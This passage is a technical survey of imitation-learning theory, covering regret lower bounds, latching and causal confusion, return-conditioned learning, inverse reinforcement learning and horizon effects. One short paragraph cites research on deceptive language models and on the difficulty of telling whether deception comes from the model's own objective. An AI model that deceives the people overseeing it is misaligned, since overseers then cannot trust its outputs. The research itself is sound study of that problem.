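To turn this into a bound, the proof uses D, the total variation distance between the two distributions of training data. It is 0 if the data are useless for telling the experts apart and 1 if they always settle the question. A standard result, Le Cam's two-point method, then says that the larger of the two expected regrets is at least

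(ΔH/4) × (1 − D)

Foster and colleagues show that D² is at most 14Δn. They choose Δ = 1/(56n), so D is at most 1/2 and the regret is at least H/(448n).

For 1,000 trajectories and 100 steps, this guarantees a loss of at least 0.0002 points. The figure is so small mostly because the proof uses loose inequalities. The direct calculation used for the fork gives 0.018 points, about 80 times as much. The constant is unimportant for the theorem, which is about how the loss grows with H and n, but it would be essential for judging a particular robot.

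No MDP with only two deterministic candidate experts can produce a bound of order H²/n. Suppose the two experts behave differently in a fraction q of episodes. Mistaking one for the other loses at most qH points, and the chance that n recordings fail to separate them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The product of these two quantities never exceeds 0.37H/n. The quiz exceeds this limit because it has 1,000 separate answers to learn, one for each rare question at each of 100 steps, and about 368 of them are still unknown after 1,000 recordings.

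The formula with D is more useful when the expert acts at random, because then even a lot of data may not be enough to identify the true candidate. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues consider experts who differ only slightly in how often they choose each action. In the simplest version, the first action decides whether the agent spends the whole episode on the left or the right, and each step on one of the two sides earns a point. One candidate goes left with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49.

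After 1,000 recordings, even the best statistical test picks the wrong candidate about 26% of the time. If the expert goes left 49% of the time and the reward is on the right, a learner that goes left at least half the time loses at least 1 point out of 100. In general, a learner cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√n from n recordings, so the regret is of order H/√n rather than H/n. The proof needs four problems, one for each combination of expert and reward, because if the reward were always on the side the expert prefers, a learner could beat the expert by going to that side every time.

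### A hidden path through a binary tree

Noise does far more damage if the learner is supposed to outperform the noisy expert. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) treats the expert's actions as suggestions that are usually but not always right. It compares the learner with an ideal policy that takes the expert's most probable action in every state. The paper proves that in some MDP, any learner without interaction needs on the order of 2ᴴ recordings to have a 3/4 chance of coming within 1/8 of the ideal policy's reward.

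The expert in this result is not especially unreliable, because in every state that the ideal policy visits, the probability of the expert's most likely action exceeds that of its second most likely action by more than 1/4.

A binary tree shows how moderate noise can have such an effect. The agent starts each episode at the root and turns left or right at each of H junctions. One hidden path ends in a reward of 1, and all others give 0. On the hidden path, the expert takes the correct turn at each junction with probability 3/4. After a wrong turn, the expert flips a fair coin at every remaining junction, so the rest of the recording contains no information about the hidden path.

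A recording follows the hidden path to the end with probability (3/4)ᴴ, which is one recording in 315 for 20 junctions and one in about 1.8 million for 50. The first few turns are easy to learn, since every recording includes the root and three quarters include the next correct junction. But the deeper junctions rarely appear, and a single wrong turn forfeits the reward. The number of recordings needed in this tree grows like (4/3)ᴴ, which is slower than the 2ᴴ in the theorem but still impractical for long episodes.

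Interaction solves the problem. The learner goes to the first junction, asks for advice in repeated episodes, follows the majority of the answers and moves on to the next junction. With 43 questions at each of 50 junctions, or 2,150 in all, it has at least a 3/4 chance of finding the whole path. Asking helps here because the expert's recordings nearly always leave the right path, while a learner that can ask can return to it and continue from there. Asking was useless in the quiz because the expert was deterministic and its recordings never left the right path.

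Some forms of interaction are not enough. Sekhari and colleagues point out that their lower bound also covers methods like AggreVaTe, which evaluates an action by letting the expert finish the episode. In the tree, a noisy expert who takes over near the root will almost certainly leave the path, even if the action before that was correct.

The result also depends on what the learner is compared with. With 50 junctions, the noisy expert reaches the reward in only one episode out of 1.8 million. A behaviour cloner that wanders in the same way therefore has almost zero regret by the definition used so far. This is consistent with the bound of order H/√n, which concerns matching the expert as it actually behaves. The exponential growth comes from requiring the learner to extract a much better policy from the expert's recordings.

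### Checking a lower-bound proof

Mistakes are easy to make when reusing these constructions, and checking a few small numbers will expose many of them. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) discusses two such problems. It presents a robot planner that uses a learned video model to predict the results of its actions, and it includes a theoretical comparison with imitation. The comparison involves many tasks with the same transition probabilities but different rewards. An imitator with K demonstrations in total has only K divided by the number of tasks for each task.

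Zhang and colleagues use the MDP with permanent states for their lower bound on imitation. They cite the part of the appendix that contains the quiz, but the quiz would not fit their setting, because its transition probabilities change with the answer key and their tasks must all have the same transition probabilities. Their bound therefore grows with H rather than H².

The first check is whether the calculated loss exceeds the total reward available. With 12 states, 2 actions, 100 steps and one demonstration per task, the uncorrected formula from the original construction gives a loss of 101 points out of 100. A learner that flips a coin at every step would lose only 50 in this MDP.

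This happens because the probabilities fail the second check, that they add up to 1. With one demonstration, each rare state has probability 1/2. The probabilities of the 11 rare states in this version therefore add up to 5.5, and the common state would need a probability of −4.5. Zhang and colleagues fix this by capping the probability of each rare state at 1/11. The single demonstration then covers one of the 11 states, and the learner loses about 45 points. The quiz, with ten rare questions, likewise has valid probabilities only if there are at least nine trajectories.

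One should also check whether the data could reveal the supposedly hidden choice in any way. In the quiz, the expert's recordings contain the same mixture of questions whatever the answer key is, so the questions reveal nothing about it. But if the same coin flip decided the answers for steps 37 and 38, a recording of either step would reveal both, and the chance that an answer stays hidden would drop from 0.37 to 0.14.

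A theorem that compares two learners depends on what information each one has. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the planner can calculate the reward of any policy on any task, including new ones, while the imitator never sees a reward. They acknowledge that this explains the whole difference. If the planner had to learn each task's reward separately, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. The theorem therefore measures the value of a success detector that works on unfamiliar tasks. It does not show that planning beats imitation when both have the same information.

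Zhang and colleagues calculate that the planner's guarantee is better than the imitator's lower bound only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴|S||A|/ε, where ε is the acceptable regret. With 100 steps, 12 states, 2 actions and an acceptable regret of 1 point, that is 2.4 billion tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The planner may well outperform the imitator with far fewer tasks, since its guarantee could be very loose, but the theorem does not prove this. Zhang and colleagues argue that their own experiments meet the condition because one robot workspace allows an open-ended list of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that rises with the fourth power of the horizon.

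## Small environments in which unlimited expert data does not help

In the quiz and at the fork, the guaranteed loss shrinks as the learner gets more expert trajectories, but some failures persist however many it gets. Even a learner that has the exact frequency of each expert action in every recorded situation can do badly, because the recordings omit information it needs when it acts for itself. That information may be something only the expert could see, how much of a good result was luck, what an untried action would have done, or what the expert was trying to achieve.

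### Two buttons, one of which pays

Suppose an episode consists of 100 presses on two buttons, left and right. One button gives 1 point per press and the other gives nothing, and a coin flip before each episode decides which is which. Only the expert knows the result of the flip, but the learner sees whether each press earns a point, and its policy can use the whole history of the episode. Theorists call this a contextual MDP, where the context is the hidden result of the flip.

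In every recording, the expert presses one button 100 times and every press pays. The learner has to guess the first press. From the second press on, at least two rules fit all the recordings perfectly:

- Repeat the last press. This earns 100 points after a lucky first guess and 0 after an unlucky one, so the average is 50.
- Switch after a failure. This earns 100 points after a lucky first guess and 99 after an unlucky one, so the average is 99.5.

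No recording contains a failed press, so the two rules have the same training loss however many recordings there are. Whether behaviour cloning fails here therefore depends on how it breaks the tie. A learner that prefers rules with fewer inputs would choose the rule that repeats, because that rule ignores the payments.

Repeating a failed press is sometimes a better guess than switching. In one variant, a failed press makes that button the rewarded one from then on. The expert's recordings are the same as before, but repeating now earns 99.5 on average and switching earns 50. A designer who builds in the switching rule is using knowledge about the buttons that isn't in the recordings.

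Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give an even smaller example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert, who knows which is which, always opens the one with the prize. A model that has learned the recordings perfectly picks each box with probability 1/2. Once it has picked, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box always contained the prize in the recordings. The correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own guess as if an informed expert had made the choice.

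### When the recordings contain failures

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can break the tie. If the expert presses the wrong button 1% of the time, a large collection of recordings contains many failed presses, nearly all followed by a switch. A cloner with unlimited data then learns to switch after a failed press and averages about 98.5 points, compared with 99 for the expert.

A different problem appears if the display that reports the payments is also unreliable. Suppose it shows the wrong result 20% of the time. When the expert presses a button and the display reports a failure, the odds that the button was nevertheless the right one are

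(0.99 × 0.2) : (0.01 × 0.8), or about 25 to 1

When the display reports a failure after the expert presses a button, the display is much more likely to be wrong than the expert. Behaviour cloning learns these odds correctly and so learns to press the same button again. But if the learner guessed the button itself, the correct odds that it was right after a reported failure are 1 to 4. Every possible history occurs in the recordings, so only one policy minimises the log loss, and that policy usually repeats its first guess, whether or not it was right.

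A short calculation shows when this happens. Let p be the chance that the expert presses the wrong button and q the chance that the display is wrong, both below 1/2. Once the learner firmly believes in the wrong button, each step changes the logarithm of the odds for that button, on average, by

(1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p) − (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)

The first term comes from the learner's own presses, which it mistakes for the expert's, and the second comes from the display. Both terms have the same form, which gets smaller as the error rate rises, so the total is positive whenever the expert's error rate p is less than the display's error rate q. A cloner can therefore get stuck on the wrong button if the expert is more reliable than the display.

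Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similarly abrupt boundaries in simulations with five buttons. On one side, the cloner eventually matched the expert. On the other, it kept repeating its first choice, which was right only one time in five, and had not recovered after 2,000 steps of contrary feedback. They call this latching. When the expert was more careless, the cloner could cope with a wider range of display errors.

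Ortega and colleagues ran a gentler version with five slot-machine arms. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.25. When a cloner chooses an arm, it multiplies its odds that the arm is best by 6. If the pull fails, it divides those odds by 3, so even a failed pull doubles them. In one run the cloner pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times.

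The remedy is to leave the learner's own choices out of the calculation and count only their results. A failed press then cuts the odds on that button to a third. Ortega and colleagues train a network to do this by letting it act during training and having the expert show, after each step, what it would have done. The network is trained with log loss on the expert's answer. They call this counterfactual teaching and note its similarity to DAgger. With two buttons, the learner presses left and sees a failure, and the expert says it would have pressed right, so the learner learns to switch.

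Swamy and colleagues prove that learners that practise in the environment can match the expert's average reward over a long episode if early mistakes are recoverable and the history eventually reveals the context. Some of these learners compare the results of their own episodes with the expert's, so they do not need to query the expert. The guarantee for behaviour cloning is weaker because it adds up errors from the whole episode, including the unavoidable early ones.

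Another experiment used simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. One learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Seeing the last five time steps instead of just the current one sharply reduced the behavioral cloner's reward, but not DAgger's.

In 2021, Ortega and colleagues left open whether a cleverer method could get the same result from recordings alone, and said that it would take assumptions about the hidden variable. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes a method that needs no access to the environment and treats the previous action as a misleading input. Swamy and colleagues doubt that strong guarantees are possible for methods of this kind. The two versions of the button game support this doubt, since no method can tell the versions apart using the recordings alone.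 A method with the right built-in assumption may do well in practice, however.

The effect is often small. Ortega and colleagues point out that rich observations may reveal the task almost at once, after which the learner's own actions add little false evidence. They expect more trouble when a chatbot has to guess a fact its user knows, such as what is on a menu, and then reads that guess as part of the conversation.

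### The brake light

A learner can make a similar mistake even if it sees everything that the expert sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. Despite having more information, it drives worse than an identical network with the dashboard masked, which has to watch for pedestrians instead and drives well.

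This is only a near-tie, because the light is still off when the expert starts to brake. If the expert brakes for 20 steps in every 200, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong when braking starts and just after it ends, which is 1% of the steps. On the road, a car following this rule never brakes, because the light never comes on by itself. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible learner should learn to look for pedestrians instead, but no amount of data resolves the two-button tie.

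De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's inputs in several control tasks and Atari games. Some cloned policies then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, and others failed completely. They also cite a driving simulation by other researchers in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

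The remedy starts with a single network trained to act on any subset of its inputs. With a light and a pedestrian, there are four subsets. The learner then finds the right subset either by asking the expert about states where the policies disagree, such as a pedestrian ahead with the light off, or by driving with each policy and comparing the rewards. Querying the expert this way took far fewer answers than DAgger, because the learner only needed them to choose among a limited set of explanations.

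Recent robot models make similar mistakes. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines three models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements: π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5. In one task, every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries, as if they had already packed one.

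Another test separated the word "red" from the movement that had accompanied it in training. GR00T-N1.6 picked the correct object in 5% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests it had memorised a movement rather than become generally confused. More episodes with the same arrangement would not have corrected this. The paper also attributes the failure partly to the models' small size and low-resolution images, so imitation may not be the only cause. As a remedy, *CofactVLA* (2026) compares the model's processing with and without the instruction and suppresses what the image alone would trigger. It reports that this raised the success rate of a real robot in unfamiliar situations by 52.3 percentage points.

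### An expert who never needs to look

Interaction solves the two-button problem because the learner can find the rewarded button by trial and error. Suppose instead that a wrong press ends the episode, and that a third button, "look", uses one step and reveals which of the other two gives the reward. A learner that looks first earns 99 points. The expert already knows the right button, so it never looks, and when the learner asks for advice it always answers "left" or "right". DAgger therefore learns to guess between them and earns 50 points on average.

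This matters for a common method in robotics, in which engineers train an expert in a simulator that reveals the exact state of the world, then train a robot that has only cameras to imitate it. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) write that the method's most notable known weakness is its failure to encourage information-gathering. They study a milder case, in which the learner's sensor shows the true state at each step except with a small probability δ.

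If the transitions are deterministic, successive readings soon identify the state, so an ideal imitator that uses the whole history loses at most a constant times δ, however long the episode. If the environment redraws the state at random at every step, earlier readings do not help identify the current one, so misreadings add up over the episode. Song and colleagues prove that in such an environment, the distance between the expert's trajectories and those of any imitator is at least of order δH until it reaches a constant.

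Part of this gap is unavoidable for any learner with the same sensor, so the expert's reward may be an unfair target. In experiments with a simulated walking humanoid, though, reinforcement learning increasingly outperformed DAgger as random motor noise grew. DAgger did best when there was no motor noise.

Song and colleagues improved the imitator by changing the expert. They trained the expert with more motor noise than the robot would face, which encouraged similar actions in similar states, so confusing two states did less harm. At a fixed noise level, the expert trained for that level was not the best teacher. *Racing the Clock* (2026), on teaching robots to search for objects, instead varies the expert's information. It compares a planner given every object's location with one that has to search room by room under uncertainty.

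*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that decides in advance whether imitation is possible when the expert and the imitator observe different variables. In one of its examples, a driver reacts to car horns but is recorded only on video. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* distinguishes variables hidden only from the learner from those also hidden from the expert. If the expert saw the variable, the learner can sometimes infer it from the history and copy the expert's response. If the expert did not see it either, it acts as noise that contaminates the recorded actions and creates false correlations.

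### Copying successes that were luck

Some methods learn from recordings of mixed quality that include the rewards, either by imitating only the trajectories with high total reward or by training a network to predict the action from the state and the trajectory's total reward. The second kind, which includes the well-known Decision Transformer, is given a high total as input when choosing actions.

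Consider a single choice between a gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, and a safe action that always pays 6. The gamble is worth −8 on average. If half of the recordings contain gambles, the result of imitation depends on which recordings the learner keeps:

| Recordings kept | Share of gambles among them | Average reward of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | −1 |
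| Those that earned 10 | 100% | −8 |
| Those that earned 6 or more | 9% | 4.7 |
| Those that earned exactly 6 | 0% | 6 |

Keeping only the most successful recordings is worse than copying all of them. More data doesn't help, because these percentages already assume unlimited data. Repeating the procedure doesn't help either, because if the learner always gambles, its next batch of successes will also be gambles.

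A lower target solves this example, but Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct one in which no target works. Action a₁ earns 1 point with probability 0.99 but appears in only 1% of the recordings. Action a₂ earns 1 point with probability 0.01 and appears in the other 99%. Among the recordings that earned a point, the two actions are equally common:

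0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01

The copy therefore chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, whereas always playing a₁ would earn 0.99. If asked for a total of 0, the only other possible total, the copy chooses a₂ almost every time. Each action's result is 99% predictable, so even a little randomness can cause a large loss.

Imitating successes still improved matters here, since the policy that produced the recordings earned only 0.02. With a single choice that either succeeds or fails, this method can never do harm. If the recordings choose action i with probability bᵢ and it succeeds with probability pᵢ, the copy's success rate is

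Σ bᵢpᵢ² / Σ bᵢpᵢ

This is at least as large as the original rate, Σ bᵢpᵢ, because the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. This rule did not apply to the gamble because its trajectories had three possible rewards, and earning 10 is a poor indicator of a good average reward.

The improvement may be tiny. In an example from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and each appears equally often in the recordings. Imitating only the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, an increase of 1% of the possible gain. Even with unlimited new data in each round, the learner would need to repeat the procedure for about 230 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time.

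*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that a learner can reliably reach a target only if selecting the trajectories that reached it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Selecting only the gambles that won raises the chance of winning in the training data from 10% to 100%, so the learner overestimates its odds. Selecting all gambles leaves the chance at 10%.

The paper's method, ESPER, therefore sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help a second network predict the random events in it. It then replaces each trajectory's reward with the average for its group. In the example, every gamble gets the label −8 and every safe choice gets 6, so asking for 6 produces the safe action. In a similar gambling task with a best possible score of 1, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1.0. In the board game Connect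 Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99. ESPER learns the groups from data, so its success in practice depends on how well it learns them.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm that repeatedly collects new trajectories and learns which actions led to which results. It shows that the algorithm need not converge to the best policy when the environment involves chance. The analysis excludes the effects of limited data and imperfect networks, so neither can cause the failure. A follow-up, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), proves that the algorithm converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments.

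The method can be impractical even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with a better and a worse branch. On the better branch, the policy that made the recordings takes the rewarding action only one time in ten, so high total rewards hardly ever occur. Low totals occur on both branches but are more common on the worse one. With H steps, learning to choose the better branch takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, or 10 billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different recordings.

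### Treatments that the doctor never gives

Instead of copying an expert's actions, a learner can use the expert's trajectories to learn a model of the environment and then plan with it. A good model also predicts the results of actions the expert did not take. But *PAC Bounds for Imitation and Model-based Batch Learning* (Nair and Doshi-Velez, 2020) proves that learning such a model can be impossible with any number of expert trajectories, even if the learner only has to choose between two models, one of which is correct.

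Their motivation is personalised medicine, so suppose there are two types of patient and three treatments, A, B and C. The doctor always gives C. The learner knows each patient's type, and knows that one of these two models gives the true cure rates:

| | A, type 1 | B, type 1 | A, type 2 | B, type 2 | C, either type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 65% |

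The doctor's records contain only the last column, which is the same in both models. A learner that commits to one model and plans with it has an even chance of giving every patient the wrong treatment, while one that copies the doctor gives C and cures 65% of patients. The published construction works the same way but uses a tree of successive choices, in which the expert always takes the rightmost branch even though there is a better one elsewhere.

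The size of this failure depends on the measure. A planner that picks a model by flipping a coin cures 70% of patients on average, which is better than the doctor, so its average regret is negative. Nair and Doshi-Velez count this as a failure because they require a policy that is, with high confidence, close to the best possible one, and half the time this planner is 40 percentage points below the best. If treatment C cured 80% instead of 65%, the planner's average regret would also be positive.

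A planner that considers both models could avoid the loss in that case. A and B each have an average cure rate of 70% across the two models, so this planner would give C. The impossibility result assumes a planner that settles on one model and plans as if it were certainly correct. The result is a good argument against planning that way from expert data, but a weaker one against planners that account for their own uncertainty.

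Nair and Doshi-Velez propose fixing this by collecting data on every action in every state. In this example, about 20 patients who received A or B would usually be enough to identify the right model. If the doctor departed from C at random for 1% of patients, finding those 20 would take about 2,000 records. In general, their bound on the amount of data grows in proportion to how thinly the records cover the states and actions that some policy might reach. The bound is infinite for the doctor's original records, which don't cover A or B. Imitation doesn't need this coverage because it never has to predict the effect of A or B, but it also can't discover that one of them is better.

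### Rewards that fit every recording

Expert data is similarly limited in inverse reinforcement learning. Many rewards make the expert's policy optimal, and once the learner knows that policy exactly, more recordings from the same environment cannot rule any of them out.

This is harmless if the learner stays in the same environment and happens to choose a reward under which the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Planning for that reward reproduces the expert's policy, with zero regret, even if the reward is wrong. The learner can fail when the chosen reward makes other policies optimal too, or when the environment changes. Suppose a courier always walks to a room that contains both a parcel desk and a coffee machine. Rewards for reaching the desk and for reaching the machine fit all the recordings equally well. In a new building where the two are in separate rooms, a learner that chose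 the coffee machine reward walks to the machine and delivers no parcels.

If the expert is good at getting what it wants, recordings from several buildings would resolve this, just as a sloping road helped to reveal what the driver wanted. Without that assumption, even recordings from every environment can't distinguish an expert who always maximises a reward R from one who always minimises −R, because the two calculations are the same. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, the recordings fit a competent tea drinker, a person who has no preference and follows a habit, and a coffee drinker who always makes the worst choice, and a learner that believes the last explanation will serve coffee.

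Recordings of an expert cannot distinguish R from −R, however varied the environments. The learner has to assume something about how the expert chooses, for instance that the expert usually acts in its own interest. That assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time, but the recordings cannot confirm it. A learner that allows for human error also has to specify which kinds of error it expects.

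Researchers who study deception in language models have a related problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the same deceptive behaviour could come from the model's own objective or from one that comes entirely from outside it. None of the paper's experimental designs could determine which, even when they gave evidence about the mechanism that produced the deception.

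Asking people to compare trajectories instead of demonstrating the task provides information about alternatives an expert would never demonstrate, but it does not guarantee the right reward either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models relied on features that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour, even after training on many comparisons.

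## How changing one assumption removes or restores a failure

The quiz's proof that any learner may lose on the order of |S|H²/n points assumes that the learner does not know the transition probabilities, that a wrong answer is fatal, and that every step has a separate answer key. Since 2020, researchers have changed each of these assumptions and obtained smaller losses. Others have changed assumptions that help the learner, such as a short list of possible actions and an expert who never makes a mistake, and found losses that grow exponentially with the horizon.

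### Knowing how the environment works

The quiz is no obstacle to a learner that knows the transition probabilities. For MDPs in general, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. With a deterministic expert, it works like this:

1. It splits the recordings at random into two halves.
2. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half.
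3. Some trajectories in the second half pass through states that the first half lacks. From these trajectories, it estimates how often the expert passes through such a state and then turns up in each later state.
4. In the missing states, it chooses actions that bring its own frequencies as close as possible to those estimates. It can calculate its own frequencies because it knows the transition probabilities.

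The regret is at most a constant times |S|H^(3/2)/n. For 100 steps, H^(3/2) is 1,000, while H² is 10,000.

By step t, the expert has met a state missing from the recordings in a fraction of about |S|t/n of episodes. MIMIC-MD has to estimate where the expert goes only in those episodes, so the error is small. Estimating frequencies over |S| states from n recordings gives an error of about √(|S|/n) if every episode counts. If only a fraction |S|t/n of them count, the error falls to

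√(|S|/n) × √(|S|t/n) = |S|√t/n

and the sum over all steps is of order |S|H^(3/2)/n.

Minimising the log loss would not find this policy, because all policies that copy the recordings give them the same probability, whatever they do in states missing from the recordings. The worst of these policies has regret of order |S|H²/n.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* shows that no learner can improve on H^(3/2) in general once there are three or more states. Its main example has four states. The agent stays in a waiting state, with a 1/n chance at each step of moving to a decision state. From there, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. A separate coin flip for each step determines which action the expert takes in the decision state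 at that step.

With 1,000 recordings and 100 steps, about 37 of the expert's choices are missing. The learner only has to send the right share of episodes to each room, so it does not need to know every choice. Of the 37 unknown choices, about 18.5 lead to the rewarded room, give or take 3. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of unknown choices. Even the best estimate of the expert's total reward is typically off by about 0.17 points for 100 steps and 0.48 for 200. This uncertainty leads to regret because either room might be the rewarded one, and a learner that sends too many episodes to the first room gains if that room is rewarded but loses if the second one is.

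The expert in this example often walks into the room that gives no reward. If the learner may assume that the expert maximises its reward, one visit to the junction is enough to identify the better room, and the regret in this MDP falls to order H/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The paper leaves open whether something similar holds in every MDP. The same assumption does not help in the quiz, because that expert already gets every point.

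### When a mistake can be undone

In the quiz, a learner can lose all H points through one wrong answer, so the recoverability µ is H. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues analyzed the case of small µ in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021). An interactive learner can reduce its regret to order µ|S|H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner restricted to recordings still has worst-case regret of order |S|H²/n, even when µ is as low as 1.

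A small change to the quiz shows why. Each question now has 1,000 possible answers, and the dead end becomes a waiting room. Only one action there leads back to the quiz, and that action changes at every step. An expert who takes over after a wrong answer loses only two points, so µ is 2.

A learner with 1,000 recordings has never seen the waiting room, because the expert never enters it. A random guess there has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the way out. On average, the learner loses about 16 of 100 points over 100 steps and 56 of 200 points over 200 steps. An interactive learner can spend one practice episode in the waiting room while the expert names the way out at each step, and use the other 999 to follow the expert. It then loses two points for each later mistake, for a total loss of about 0.7 points over 100 steps and 1.5 over 200.

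### Counting trajectories instead of steps

Both results so far allow a separate rule for each step. Most learners in practice are neural networks that use the same weights throughout, and for these Foster and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning with the log loss can avoid quadratic growth. Let |Π| be the number of policies in the learner's class and R the largest possible total reward. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

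regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

When each step can earn one point, R equals H and the bound is linear in the horizon.

The older proof starts from the error rate per step, which is how it picks up two factors of H. Foster and colleagues instead count trajectories that contain any mistake at all:

1. Let ρ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once during an episode that the expert plays. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing and any other loses at most R, so the regret is at most Rρ.
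2. The value of ρ is the same if the learner plays and the expert looks on, because the two visit the same states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no factor of H.
3. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories.
4. Minimising the log loss selects the policy under which the recordings are most probable, and a standard theorem bounds the squared distance for that policy by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

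If the learner's policies are deterministic too, a few lines of arithmetic give nearly the same result. A policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere in 1% of episodes has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.00004, of matching all of 1,000 recordings. With 1,000 policies in the class, the chance that any policy at least this bad matches them all is at most 4.3%. Otherwise, the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in fewer than 1% of episodes and loses less than 1 point out of 100, or 2 out of 200. Longer episodes increase this bound only because there are more points to lose. From the same recordings, the older argument shows only that the error rate per step is below 1%, which at 100 steps is compatible with losing everything.

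This is consistent with the quiz because the bound also depends on log |Π|, which is 7.6 when each of the 11 questions has one answer and 762 when each has a separate answer at each of 100 steps. That increase supplies the missing factor of H. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues had already found this contrast for experts who choose actions by a linear formula. Foster and colleagues extended it to any class of policies and to a loss that practitioners already use.

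The new bound also weakens the case for interaction. With shared parameters, the best comparable guarantee for DAgger is of order µH log |Π|/n, which is an improvement only if µ is well below 1. The two-state example shows that even learners that can query the expert cannot do better than H/n in the worst case.

Interaction can still help in particular problems, for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the MDP contains a state that reveals which expert the learner is imitating. The expert never visits that state, so neither behaviour cloning nor DAgger benefits from it, but a learner that seeks it out needs only a handful of episodes.

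Another example is value-based imitation, such as AggreVaTe, in which the expert tells the learner how much reward each available action would give up. Foster and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the expert chooses at random according to a complicated rule, although it is easy to learn which actions are good. A learner that sees only the expert's choices, whether recorded or given on request, needs more data as the rule gets more complicated, but the number of episodes AggreVaTe needs to match the expert does not depend on the rule's complexity. Adding the values to the recordings does not help unless the learner can also ask about the states it reaches itself.

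### The horizon in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon. Under the theorem, regret should then stay the same as the horizon grows. Regret was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as episodes got longer in BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

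Regret did rise with the horizon in a third task, in which a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and it rose slightly in a driving game with obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute this to log |Π|, since a longer task may need a more complicated expert. In support, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights grew with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the driving. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since the theory can then be made to fit regret that rises with the horizon as well as regret that stays level.

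The experiments also don't show that the log loss caused the good results. Squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game, the only tasks where Foster and colleagues managed to compare the two losses.

### An expert who chooses at random

The linear bound requires a deterministic expert. For experts who randomise, Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order H/√n applies even with shared parameters. Ignoring constants, this bound falls to one point only with 10,000 trajectories for 100 steps and 40,000 for 200, compared with 100 and 200 for a deterministic expert. Quadratic growth therefore returns, this time in the amount of data needed, and asking the expert questions does not remove it.

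This seems to clash with a 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that when the states can be listed in a table, behaviour cloning has an average regret of order |S|H² log(n)/n even if the expert randomises. For large n, that is far below H/√n.

The difference comes from averaging. In the earlier example, suppose the expert is equally likely to go left or right on its first step, and only the left side gives reward, at one point per step. A cloner that copies the frequencies in 1,000 recordings will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, so over 100 steps it gains or loses 1.6 points relative to the expert. Over many sets of recordings, the gains and losses cancel and the average regret is zero. But an engineer has only one set, and Foster and colleagues' lower bound describes the regret that can occur with a single set.

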